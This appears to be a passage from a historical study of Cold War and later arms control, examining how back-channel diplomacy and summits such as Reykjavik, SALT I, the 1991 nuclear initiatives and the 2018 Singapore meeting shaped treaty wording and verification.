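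The final treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. At Reykjavik Gorbachev had offered only to freeze the shorter-range ones and negotiate about them later. The two governments spent much of 1987 on verification, and Ridgway continued negotiating the details with a Soviet deputy foreign minister over a telephone line from her house. They added several things that the leaders had not worked out:

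- Each country declared how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were. Graham recalled a Soviet colonel saying, as he handed over the data, that he would have been shot for it a week earlier.
- Inspectors first checked this baseline and then watched the missiles being destroyed. Each country could also make a limited number of short-notice inspections, starting at twenty a year.
- American monitors stayed at the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk, where the X-ray sensor checked what left the factory. Soviet monitors went to a Hercules plant in Utah, whose owners learned of the choice the night before the announcement.

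Improvising part of the Utah arrangement did little harm, but staff could not have improvised the data exchange. Graham said the Soviets offered almost more information than Washington wanted, since Washington would have to disclose the same information about itself.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. Many senators thought the inspections were inadequate, and some demanded to see the negotiating record. Technical experts returned to Geneva to work out further details, and the Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5 on 27 May 1988. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev had accepted lopsided cuts, which Leonid Brezhnev had rejected in 1977.

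The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. The treaty had lasted 31 years, and the dispute that ended it did not involve a clause improvised at Reykjavik.

### Had Moscow already accepted inspections?

Graham credited Reykjavik with making on-site inspection "the bedrock of arms control". According to the minutes, Gorbachev did offer it there, but in his opening presentation, before Reagan had given him anything in return, so he must have decided on it earlier.

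Other evidence also suggests that the Soviet position on inspection changed before Reykjavik. In August, the Politburo had overruled Akhromeyev's objections to inspecting conventional forces. In September, the Soviet Union accepted the Stockholm Document, which allowed foreign inspectors to check military activities on its European territory. The National Security Archive also says that Moscow agreed to "radical verification measures" during the diplomacy that followed Gorbachev's January plan, but gives no details or date. The surprise at Reykjavik probably didn't cause the change, though it gave Gorbachev an occasion to announce it to Reagan in person.

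### The walk in the woods

Nitze had tried a private bargain on the same missiles four years earlier. On 16 July 1982, while leading the American delegation in Geneva, he went for a walk in the Jura mountains with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and they worked out a package that neither government had authorised. Each country could have 75 medium-range missile launchers in Europe. The Soviet Union would keep SS-20s with three warheads each, 225 warheads in all, and freeze its launchers in Asia at 90. The United States would give up the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that could reach Soviet territory in minutes, and deploy slower cruise missiles instead, four to a launcher and 300 in all.

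Washington and Moscow both rejected the package. Weinberger's Defense Department objected to giving up the Pershing II while the Soviet Union kept its own fast missiles, and Reagan agreed. The first American missiles arrived in Europe late in 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

Nitze negotiated the package without most of his own government, and when the ministries in Washington rejected it, they prevented a treaty that would have been hard to verify. Inspectors or satellites would have had to count mobile launchers against limits of 75 in Europe and 90 in Asia, and the two negotiators had no inspection scheme ready. Supporters of closed talks may still say that two sensible negotiators found a fair compromise and their ministries rejected it. Nobody in 1982 could know that a complete ban would become available, and Europe went through several tense years before it did.

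Privacy worked better in 1986 partly because Reagan and Gorbachev were in the building and could approve what Nitze and Akhromeyev had agreed within a few hours. The Soviet leadership had also changed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from procedure.

### Would the terms have come anyway?

Most of Gorbachev's important concessions did not depend on the summit. Before he left Moscow, he had prepared the 50 per cent cut and told the Politburo that he might give way on British and French weapons. His negotiators in Geneva could have announced both. Presenting everything as a package may even have delayed the INF Treaty, because American officials had expected to agree on medium-range missiles alone.

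Gorbachev also did not get what he wanted in exchange for his concessions. Shultz thought Gorbachev could never really take them back after making them in front of Reagan, and told the president that the Soviets were "stuck" with them. Unlike Hughes's use of surprise, Gorbachev's mainly improved the other side's position.

The case for the summit rests on the terms the two sides settled that weekend. Shultz says the leaders broke a bureaucratic stalemate over missiles in Asia, the counting of bombers and equal totals. Gorbachev told Reagan on the first morning that negotiators had considered 50 or 100 variants and were practically at an impasse. Officials in Geneva might eventually have reached the same figures, but Gorbachev wanted quick results, and his position in Moscow was not secure. He warned Reagan that he might be unable to make the same offers in a year.

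On the evidence so far, surprise sped up an agreement that both staffs already understood, but it did not secure anything that the American military and the allies firmly opposed. Gorbachev's detailed negotiating instructions could test this. The face-to-face bargaining probably mattered little if the Politburo had approved 100 warheads in Asia as a fallback before he left, but it mattered a good deal more if he went beyond his instructions, as some well-informed observers believe. The American black book would also help show whether the agencies had already cleared the 6,000 and 1,600 ceilings and the bomber rule. Moscow's orders to its Geneva delegation that autumn might show whether it was about to offer the same terms there.

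## What back channels do to treaty text and inspection terms

Critics of back channels expect leaders who shut out their own experts to sign vague or unverifiable terms. SALT I is a good test because two sets of Americans negotiated it and many of their records are now public. Gerard Smith's delegation met Vladimir Semenov's Soviet delegation in Helsinki and Vienna. Henry Kissinger also negotiated with Soviet Ambassador Dobrynin from January 1971, and Smith did not find out for more than four months.

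The talks ended in May 1972 with the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Apart from a later dispute about testing missile defences, most complaints about loose drafting concern the Interim Agreement.

### The announcement of May 1971

At the end of 1970 Moscow wanted to limit missile defences before offensive missiles, while President Nixon wanted to limit both together. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, use White House tapes to show how Nixon and Kissinger kept the question from the secretaries of state and defense and from Smith, whom Nixon distrusted. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered Dobrynin an agreement on missile defences coupled with a freeze on new launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

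The text became vaguer as Kissinger and Dobrynin worked on it. Kissinger described the drafts to Nixon that March in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The first barred both countries from starting an ICBM launcher after 1 April 1971 or completing one after 1 January 1972. Dobrynin said Moscow could not easily consider dates before its Communist Party congress and would prefer something shorter. By 16 March the draft had no dates, and at Dobrynin's request the freeze covered "strategic offensive weapons" instead of missile launchers.

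Kissinger told Nixon that the new phrase did not change the substance, but warned that the two governments had yet to define it and that Moscow might use it to bring in bombers and American forces in Europe. He accepted the loose wording anyway to get a commitment in principle.

Meanwhile, the secrecy confused the official talks. In early May, at a dinner and then on a boat trip, Semenov told Smith that Moscow might couple a limit on missile defences with an offensive freeze. Smith had never heard of the idea and reported it as a new Soviet proposal. In a telephone call on 11 May, which the State Department has published, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that he could not correct Smith, "because no one knows I have talked with you". Smith also thought the package included limits on testing anti-aircraft missiles, which a government might try to turn into missile defences. Kissinger admitted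 that he and Dobrynin had not discussed such limits.

Dobrynin insisted that Semenov's delegation knew nothing of the channel. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* that the Kremlin did inform Semenov, who then looked for a better deal from Smith. If Krepon is right, only the American delegation was negotiating without knowing about the channel.

The first gap to cause trouble concerned timing. A Soviet note, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, accepted a freeze "in principle" but put off the details until after an agreement on missile defences. Kissinger wanted the Soviet premier's letter to Nixon to say that the two governments would conclude both agreements at the same time. Dobrynin replied that the letter already implied this and that asking Moscow again would take another two weeks. Kissinger settled for recording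 the American understanding in a note. Within days of the public announcement, Semenov's delegation said it would turn to the freeze only after the two sides had fully negotiated the missile-defence agreement. Waiting two more weeks might have prevented that argument, though the Politburo could also have refused to change the letter.

Kissinger finally told Smith on 19 May, over breakfast at the White House. By his own account, Smith called the drafting imprecise and said people would criticise two governments for agreeing to agree. He also thought the wording weakened his bargaining position, because it assumed that a deal on missile defences would follow. He liked the outcome but told Kissinger he could take no responsibility for the text. Kissinger said it was too late to change it. The next day Nixon announced on television that the two governments would concentrate on missile defences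 that year and agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. He did not say whether those measures covered submarines.

### What counted as a "heavy" missile

A year later Nixon and Kissinger settled the last disputes at a summit in Moscow, while Smith's delegation stayed in Helsinki. One dispute was about the heavy Soviet missiles that Jimmy Carter would try to cut in 1977. Article II of the Interim Agreement, which the National Academies reprint, forbids converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones but defines neither term.

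Smith's delegation knew this was a weakness. It had asked for a definition, the Soviet delegation had refused, and on 26 May the Americans put their own on record. They would count a missile as heavy if it was significantly larger than the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres. By early 1975 the Soviet Union was replacing the SS-11 with the SS-19, at about 100 cubic metres, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a paper by critics of SALT. The State Department concluded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), by a RAND Corporation analyst, quotes Defense Secretary James Schlesinger telling Senator Henry Jackson that the Soviets had violated only "our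 interpretation of our unilateral statement".

This defect came from a Soviet refusal in the official talks, and the improvised summit came closer to fixing it than the delegations had. According to the White House minutes of 23 May, Nixon suggested a unilateral American statement about missile size. Leonid Brezhnev disliked the idea because it would look like "one kind of an agreement in Moscow and another in Washington". He proposed instead that neither silos nor missiles should grow significantly. Nixon accepted this and, thinking the matter settled, offered to drop the American request for a limit on mobile missiles. Brezhnev then left to telephone his colleagues. He could reach only one, and came back saying that for now the two sides should keep the Helsinki text, which dealt only with silos.

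Brezhnev's proposed limit on missile size was not revived. The minutes do not show who objected to it, but the Soviet military had good reason to object because the SS-19 was already in development. Brezhnev had offered a better clause than his delegation would have, but he could not keep the offer open because he had not cleared it at home. At the same meeting, he and Nixon agreed that a country's two missile-defence sites should be at least 1,500 kilometres apart, but the ABM Treaty set the minimum at 1,300.

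A satellite cannot measure a missile inside its silo, but American intelligence worked out the size of the SS-19 around the time the Soviet Union began deploying it. The United States could therefore probably have checked Soviet compliance with an agreed definition.

### How far a silo could grow

On 22 May a working group in Helsinki agreed on "no significant increase" in the dimensions of silos. Nixon and Kissinger wanted a number. Brezhnev suggested 5 or 10 per cent, and Nixon suggested 10 or 15.

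The minutes for 25 May, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, show how quickly the wording changed. Kissinger began by accepting a Soviet draft that allowed no increase. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko at once offered to forbid only a "substantial" increase and called this a concession to the Americans. Kissinger said they could not do this every eight hours after getting agreement in Washington. Late that night Leonid Smirnov, who oversaw Soviet military industry, asked what they would do about a silo that had grown by 15½ per cent.

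The final understanding allowed an increase of no more than "10–15 per cent". A range makes a poor limit, because it leaves open whether 12 per cent is a breach. The understanding also left unclear which dimensions could grow. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth and on the square of its diameter:

- If only the depth grows by 15 per cent, the volume also grows by 15 per cent.
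- If only the diameter grows by 15 per cent, the volume grows by 32 per cent (1.15² ≈ 1.32).
- If both grow by 15 per cent, the volume grows by 52 per cent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

Paul Nitze, a member of Smith's delegation, argued that the negotiating history ruled out the third reading. A clause stating the volume would have made it unnecessary to rely on that history, which lay in the memories and notes of a few people. Smirnov himself recalled that the Americans had proposed figures in cubic metres at Helsinki. The choice of unit is therefore explained by Soviet resistance, and the range by late-night drafting. But a range was still tighter than the working group's "significant", so Nixon and Kissinger improved on their delegation's text on this point.

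The clause was easy enough to check but did little to limit the size of the missiles. American intelligence could watch silos being rebuilt by satellite and found none that exceeded the limit. The SS-19 still fitted, although it was about 45 per cent larger than the SS-11. A missile that ignites inside its silo needs space around it for exhaust gases, and designers can use some of that space for a wider missile. A missile needs even less space around it if compressed gas ejects it before it ignites.

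### Trading old missiles for submarines

The back channel did more damage to the rules on submarines. Smith had proposed a straight freeze on submarine missiles. According to a State Department note on early 1972, Kissinger had meanwhile given Dobrynin a different proposal, which would let the Soviet Union exchange old submarines for new ones. Dobrynin suggested leaving submarines out, and Nixon was inclined to agree. On 31 March Kissinger told Nixon that he didn't think they wanted submarine missiles included, but he didn't see how they could go against the Joint Chiefs. Krepon quotes the exchange in Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012). The Chiefs had no part in the channel, but Kissinger still had to consider what they would oppose in public.

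In April Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow, where Brezhnev gave him a paper that would allow the Soviet Union 950 missiles on 62 submarines. The number 62 had come from Kissinger, who started with American intelligence's estimate of 41 to 43 modern Soviet boats, added enough to replace the old submarines, which made 48, and then added more to replace the oldest ICBMs. The two governments agreed on the ceiling but not on the baseline, because the Soviets treated 48 as the number of modern boats they were entitled to before they had to scrap anything.

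In *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1972), Kissinger told Smith on 21 May that the United States could not accept 48 modern boats as the starting point. Two days later Brezhnev asked Nixon to confirm 48, and Nixon answered, "Forty-eight new ones; actually 62." Smirnov later said that Moscow had heard in March that Nixon would accept 48.

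The choice of baseline decided how many old missiles the Soviet Union would have to scrap before it could have 950 modern ones at sea. By 25 May the negotiators had four versions in play, and subtraction gives the result of each:

| Existing Soviet force | Old missiles to scrap |
|---|---|
| 768 missiles, all on 48 modern boats | 182 |
| 740, all modern | 210 |
| 740, including 30 on old nuclear-powered boats (H-class) | 240 |
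| 740, including about 100 on old nuclear and diesel boats (H- and G-class) | 310 |

Kissinger thought he had made clear that his figures included both old classes. Dobrynin disagreed about what Kissinger had told him, and Kissinger conceded that the ambassador "didn't pretend to know all the details". Smith had been clearer on 19 May, when he told Semenov that 740 was roughly the total for all three classes of Soviet missile submarine. The confusion came from figures that two non-specialists had exchanged in private, although the delegation had a precise explanation.

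Just before the meeting of 25 May broke up for a performance of *Swan Lake*, Smirnov said that the figure of 740 included every nuclear-powered submarine. This surprised Kissinger and settled the question of the H-class. After the ballet, Kissinger proposed leaving the old diesel submarines out of the count unless the Soviet Union put modern missiles on them. He handed over an English text. When Dobrynin asked for a Russian one, Kissinger replied that he had no Russian expert on his staff.

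In *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, Smith (1972) replied from Helsinki to a telephone inquiry. He did not feel "sufficiently clued in" to give firm advice, but he outlined a compromise much like Kissinger's. He then had second thoughts and urged a harder line because he believed the exemption for diesel boats gave the Soviets a "free ride". Kissinger answered that these boats carried only 60 short-range missiles and had to surface to fire them. His reply seems fair, and it suggests that bringing Smith to Moscow would have changed how the clause was explained more than what it said.

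Kissinger later denied that a deadline had forced him to hurry. The minutes partly support him, since he ended the session by accepting that nobody would sign the next day. The Soviets then gave way, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the evening of 26 May after all.

The clause was confusing, but the United States could check most of it by using satellites to watch old launch sites on land and new submarines leaving port. The two governments did not agree on dismantling procedures until July 1974. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling 41 launchers, admitted this in the joint consultative commission before the Americans raised it, and agreed to start no more submarines on sea trials until it had caught up. Submarines still under construction were harder to count because the agreement's ban on deliberate concealment exempted existing construction practices, so a submarine could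 stay out of sight in a covered shipyard.

The published agreement allowed the United States 44 missile submarines, three more than it had, but left out Nixon's private assurance to Brezhnev that he would not build the extra three. The secret commitment did not harm verification, but it was the kind Harold Nicolson had opposed. In 1974 Jackson accused Kissinger of making secret deals over submarine missiles, which Kissinger denied.

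### The inspection quota

Ten years earlier, private talks about nuclear tests had produced a misunderstanding over the number of inspections to be allowed each year. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of a fixed number of suspicious events in the Soviet Union annually.

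On 30 October 1962, two days after Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke privately in New York with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy on 19 December that Dean had said two to four inspections a year would be enough, and he offered two to three. Kennedy replied that Dean remembered mentioning only eight to ten, already down from the 12 to 20 Washington had wanted before. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three. That spring he told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because the Americans had said three would be enough, and that the Americans had made him look foolish.

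Dean and Kuznetsov had no agreed note of their conversation, so nobody can say which of them was right. Dean may not have been the only source, because Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had also talked informally with a Soviet scientist about low numbers. If several people hinted privately at what Washington might accept, Moscow could easily have come away with a figure that no American had authorised.

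An agreed record might not have saved the ban on underground tests. The two governments had not settled how large an area the inspectors could search or who would be on the teams. The value of an inspection quota also depended on the seismographs. In an invented example, seismographs leave 70 events a year unexplained, and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits have a 42 per cent chance. If better seismographs reduce the unexplained events to 30, including the same five tests, three visits have a 43 per cent chance. Specialists might therefore have narrowed the gap between the two governments in a way that haggling over the quota could not.

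The misunderstanding may even have helped for a time. Khrushchev made his offer because he thought it would be enough for a treaty, and he might have offered no inspections at all if Dean's figure of eight to ten had reached him clearly.

### The test ban of 1963

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech at American University that called for a new attitude toward the Soviet Union. He announced talks in Moscow on a test ban and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Ted Sorensen, his speechwriter, prepared the speech with a few White House advisers. They did not ask the departments for proposals and showed senior officials the draft only at the last moment.

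The treaty had a longer history than the speech, which was prepared in secret. The United States and Britain had published a draft of a partial ban in August 1962. In early July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests, and Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, completed the negotiations in Moscow between 15 and 25 July. The negotiators could work quickly because their staffs had studied the subject for years.

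The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It does not provide for inspections, because each country could detect such explosions with its own instruments. Perry notes that in July 1963 Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors for a test ban. Three years earlier, Soviet spokesmen had called satellite spying unlawful.

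Kennedy still needed the backing of the Joint Chiefs, whose opposition might have led the Senate to reject the treaty. They supported it on four conditions: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 that September. The conditions did not change the text, but they helped ensure that testing continued underground, and the United States has carried out more nuclear tests since the treaty than before it. The negotiators had made the treaty verifiable by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree how to verify a ban on them.

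### Soviet secrecy and the missing baseline

The Soviet government hid military facts from its own diplomats as well. John Newhouse's *Cold Dawn* (1973), an early history of SALT I, describes how General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. Dobrynin told Kissinger that Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, "wouldn't know anything about the military thing".

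The Americans therefore supplied the names and most of the numbers for both sides' weapons. When Kissinger asked about H-class submarines on 25 May, Smirnov replied, "If you classify our appropriate submarines as H." Kissinger later told the Soviets that they did not have to confirm his figure for missiles on the diesel boats. This arrangement also gave the Soviet military a good idea of what American intelligence could count.

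The Interim Agreement stopped both countries from starting new ICBM launchers without stating how many they already had. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the Soviet force at 1,618 launchers, while Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, puts it at 1,607. The difference of 11 hardly mattered militarily, but it shows that the freeze on ICBMs had no agreed baseline.

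In SALT II the Americans insisted on an agreed data base. According to Strobe Talbott's *Endgame* (1979), when the Soviets supplied their figures, Semenov remarked that this undid four hundred years of Russian history, then added that perhaps it was not a bad thing. The memorandum signed in June 1979 listed 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers, or 2,504 in all. The two governments also agreed to distinguish light from heavy missiles by launch weight and the weight a missile could deliver, a distinction they had left undefined in 1972.

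Delegations did most of this work, and they had more time than Nixon and Kissinger had in Moscow. But the Soviet military also had to allow it. American experts had wanted precise terms in SALT I too, so adding more experts would not have produced a Soviet data base in 1972.

### Separating the channel from the dispute

Krepon concludes that the secrecy of SALT I "did not produce better outcomes" and contributed to a backlash at home two years later. The Office of the Historian's editors find "a dialogue of miscommunication" in the messages between Smith and Kissinger. Neither judgement shows that the back channel caused the weak clauses, since Kissinger used it mostly for the hardest questions, which might have produced weak clauses anyway.

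The agreement's most damaging omission, a ban on putting several warheads on each missile, had little to do with the back channel. Kieninger describes how the State Department wanted the ban while the White House and the Pentagon opposed it. At a National Security Council meeting in 1969, Smith warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon had heard this expert advice and went ahead anyway. The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several warheads in 1974.

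Earlier drafts are the best guide to whether the back channel caused the problems in the disputed clauses. If Moscow had already rejected precise wording from the delegation, as it did with heavy missiles, the channel did not cause the later vagueness. The channel probably did cause the problem where the leaders used different figures from the delegation's correct ones, as with the submarine baseline.

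The delegations drafted much more of the ABM Treaty, but a comparison with it would favour the official talks even if the back channel had done no harm. This is because both governments had largely decided that they did not want to pay for large missile defences, whereas both were still modernising their offensive missiles.

Soviet instructions from April and May 1972 would be the most useful evidence on the submarine case. Smirnov said his side had always counted the old nuclear-powered boats in the 740. If Semenov's instructions also included them, Smith could have settled the point in Helsinki with one question, had he known which figures Kissinger and Dobrynin were using. If Moscow was instead keeping the baseline vague to see what it could get, the Soviets would have refused a better-informed Smith earlier, and the two governments might have had to leave submarines out of the agreement.

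## Agreements announced without verification

SALT I had some confusing clauses, but satellites could check compliance with most of them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced nuclear cuts that no other government could check and invited Moscow to match them. The two countries then withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons. In June 2018 Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un signed a statement in Singapore that also had no provision for verification, and North Korea is now enlarging its uranium plants. Libya's promise to disarm in December 2003 surprised the public just as much, but American and British specialists had already visited its weapons sites.

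### Three weeks in September 1991

Both superpowers had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea, such as artillery shells, mines and torpedoes. After hard-line Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, Washington began to worry about who controlled the Soviet weapons. Joshua Epstein, a Brookings Institution analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*, thought problems of command and control had become a bigger danger than Moscow's heavy missiles.

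On 5 September Bush asked his senior advisers for new ideas. A small group of officials had a plan ready within three weeks, partly because they could draw on earlier proposals. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had wanted to ban nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s, and NATO had already called for talks on short-range weapons to begin that autumn. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush was also taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled in his memoirs that he had once recommended giving up nuclear artillery, but that the service chiefs and the Pentagon's civilian officials had opposed him. They changed their minds after the coup.

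The allies had almost no say. Koch writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that selected heads of government and NATO's secretary-general received letters on the morning of 27 September, the day of the speech. Bush also telephoned the French, British and German leaders, Gorbachev, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin to ask for their reactions, but there was no time for detailed consultation.

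That evening Bush said on television that the United States would carry out its cuts whatever Moscow did. Gorbachev telephoned him on 5 October with a matching list. The History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) describes papers that include transcripts of both leaders' calls. Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

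| Tactical weapons | United States, September 1991 | Soviet Union, October 1991 | Russia, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all | Stop production and destroy the stockpile |
| Nuclear mines | No separate pledge | Destroy all | Stop production and destroy the stockpile |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft | Remove all, destroy many and store the rest | Remove all, destroy some and store the rest | Destroy a third |
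| Air-defence warheads | No pledge | Move to central stores and destroy some | Destroy half |
| Air force bombs and missiles | No pledge | No unilateral pledge | Destroy half |

Both presidents also announced changes to their long-range forces. Gorbachev said he would take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, an American assessment from later that month published by The Black Vault, noted that some of them were already out of service. The Americans could tell because the two countries had exchanged data on their long-range missiles in September 1990 for the START treaty. The Americans had no such data on tactical warheads.

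### Could a treaty have acted in time?

The Soviet Union dissolved three months after Bush's speech. By early May 1992 its tactical warheads were all in Russia, where disputes between the new republics could not affect them, and in July Bush said the American withdrawals were complete. By comparison, START took nine years to negotiate and over three more years to enter into force, partly because four countries had inherited Soviet long-range weapons.

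A treaty on tactical weapons would also have been harder to verify. START mostly counted missiles and bombers. But the guns and aircraft that could deliver tactical nuclear weapons also delivered conventional ones, so counting them would have revealed little about the nuclear stockpile. Inspectors would have had to count warheads inside guarded stores, which no treaty had allowed. Negotiators very probably could not have settled this before the Soviet Union broke up.

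A hypothetical example shows when speed matters more than certainty. Suppose a country has 10,000 warheads that thieves or rebels might seize, and each warhead adds the same risk every year it exists. An unverified pledge eliminates 7,500 immediately, while a treaty eliminates 9,500 after four years of talks.

- Over ten years, the pledge leaves 25,000 warhead-years of risk (2,500 × 10). The treaty leaves 43,000 (10,000 × 4 + 500 × 6).
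- The treaty comes out ahead only after 19 years.
- A pledge now and a treaty in four years would leave 13,000 (2,500 × 4 + 500 × 6), which is better than either alone.

In 1991 the danger was greatest in the first few months, which strengthens the case for the pledge. But a pledge may remove the pressure for a treaty. The talks NATO had wanted that autumn never took place.

Bush could do without verification because he had little to lose if Moscow cheated. The Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance, had dissolved that July, so short-range weapons in Germany no longer had a sensible target. According to Koch, only two of Bush's proposals required the Soviets to reciprocate: a dialogue between the two governments, and the formal agreement that became START II. The presidents signed START II in January 1993, but it never entered into force, so the unverified part of the speech achieved more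 than the part that depended on a treaty.

In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Sokov and Potter (2018) recommend the initiatives as a model for times when formal negotiations are likely to meet resistance, because a president can make cuts this way without legislative approval. The model works best for weapons a government would be glad to give up anyway. It would be much riskier for weapons whose loss would leave a country worse off if the other side secretly kept its own.

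### What Russia kept

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, calls the initiatives the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date, but says compliance with them is hard to determine. The initiatives were set out in speeches, and neither government ever defined exactly which weapons they covered or what "eliminating" them involved.

American officials complained publicly in 2004 and 2006 that Russia was falling short of its pledges. In 2005 a Russian general told them that Moscow was reconsidering some of these and might not carry out all of them. By 2020 Washington had concluded, largely from its own intelligence and statements by Russian officers, that Russia was keeping nuclear warheads for its army's short-range missiles, including the Iskander, despite its promise to destroy them all. The U.S. government kept some of its evidence secret, and the Federation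 of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised that year's arms-control compliance findings in general for offering little evidence. The U.S. Department of State (2023) still included a chapter on the initiatives in its compliance report.

Russia's foreign ministry said in 2018 that the country had cut its tactical nuclear weapons by 75 per cent. Nobody outside Russia can check this, because there was no agreed baseline. Estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 weapons to nearly 22,000, so a 75 per cent cut could have left between 3,000 and 5,500. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate with low confidence that Russia now has about 1,794, and the US military says "up to 2,000". If these estimates are roughly right, Russia has cut more in total than it claims, while breaking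 its promise to give up an entire class of weapons. Kristensen and colleagues also report that a nuclear storage site in Belarus seems to be nearing completion, although Russia said in 2018 that it kept all its tactical nuclear weapons on its own territory.

A treaty with inspections might not have prevented the breach. The INF Treaty defined its terms carefully, yet Russia kept its banned cruise missile even though American officials raised it at more than 30 senior meetings between 2013 and 2019. But the officials could show their allies which articles Russia was breaking, and NATO backed them. The two governments had held no substantive discussion of tactical weapons since the mid-2000s, and they had no commission to hear complaints about those weapons.

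Washington later tried to make the pledges verifiable. In 1994 and 1995 the two governments discussed exchanging data on their warhead stockpiles, but the talks ended without an agreement. In 1997 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to explore openness measures for tactical weapons as part of a future treaty, which was never negotiated. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it told the president to seek talks on tactical weapons, but Moscow was not interested. By then Russia's conventional forces were weaker than NATO's, so tactical weapons mattered more to Moscow than they had in 1991. The United States had meanwhile destroyed most of the weapons it could have traded. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in this category an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized'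 Treaty*.

The best time to ask for a data exchange was therefore probably the winter of 1991–92, when Moscow wanted American help moving its warheads safely. Asking then would not necessarily have delayed the withdrawals.

### Singapore, June 2018

On 8 March 2018 South Korean envoys told Trump that Kim wanted to meet him, and Trump accepted immediately. Diplomats had three months to prepare, interrupted when Trump cancelled the summit on 24 May and revived it a week later. American and North Korean officials were still working on a text in Singapore the night before the leaders met.

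Stephen Sestanovich, who was at the 1986 Reykjavik summit as a White House official, compared it with the planned Trump-Kim summit in *Singapore and Reykjavik*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview given just after the Singapore meeting was cancelled. Reagan and Gorbachev had met before and exchanged detailed letters, and their negotiators had been working for years, whereas Trump and Kim had no such preparation. Sestanovich still thought Trump and Kim would have learned things about each other that advisers could not tell them, if experts were on hand to protect the president from big mistakes.

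The leaders signed a short joint statement on 12 June. It had four points:

- The two countries would establish new relations.
- They would try to build a lasting peace on the Korean Peninsula.
- North Korea would "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula".
- They would recover the remains of soldiers missing from the Korean War, and return those already identified.

The statement had no timetable, list of weapons or verification procedure. When reporters asked why it did not mention verification, Trump said there had been no time. The statement also did not define "denuclearization", although North and South Korea had done so in a 1992 joint declaration, in which they promised not to make or possess nuclear weapons or have uranium enrichment plants. That declaration was easier to reach because the United States had just removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea under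 Bush's initiative, but the two Koreas never agreed on inspections.

American officials took "denuclearization" to mean that North Korea would give up its weapons. In December 2018 North Korea's state news agency said that the term also meant removing the American nuclear threat to the North, and that this had to come first. The threat could include bombers and submarines based thousands of kilometres away, and perhaps the American alliance with South Korea. Each leader could therefore sign the commitment to denuclearization without accepting the other's meaning.

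Trump made the most concrete commitment of the day at his press conference, where he said the United States would stop its "war games" with South Korea. South Korea's defence ministry said it needed to find out what he meant, and the American command there said it had received no new guidance. The Pentagon insisted that Defence Secretary James Mattis had been consulted, but the officers who ran the exercises plainly had not. Within a week the two allies suspended their large August exercise.

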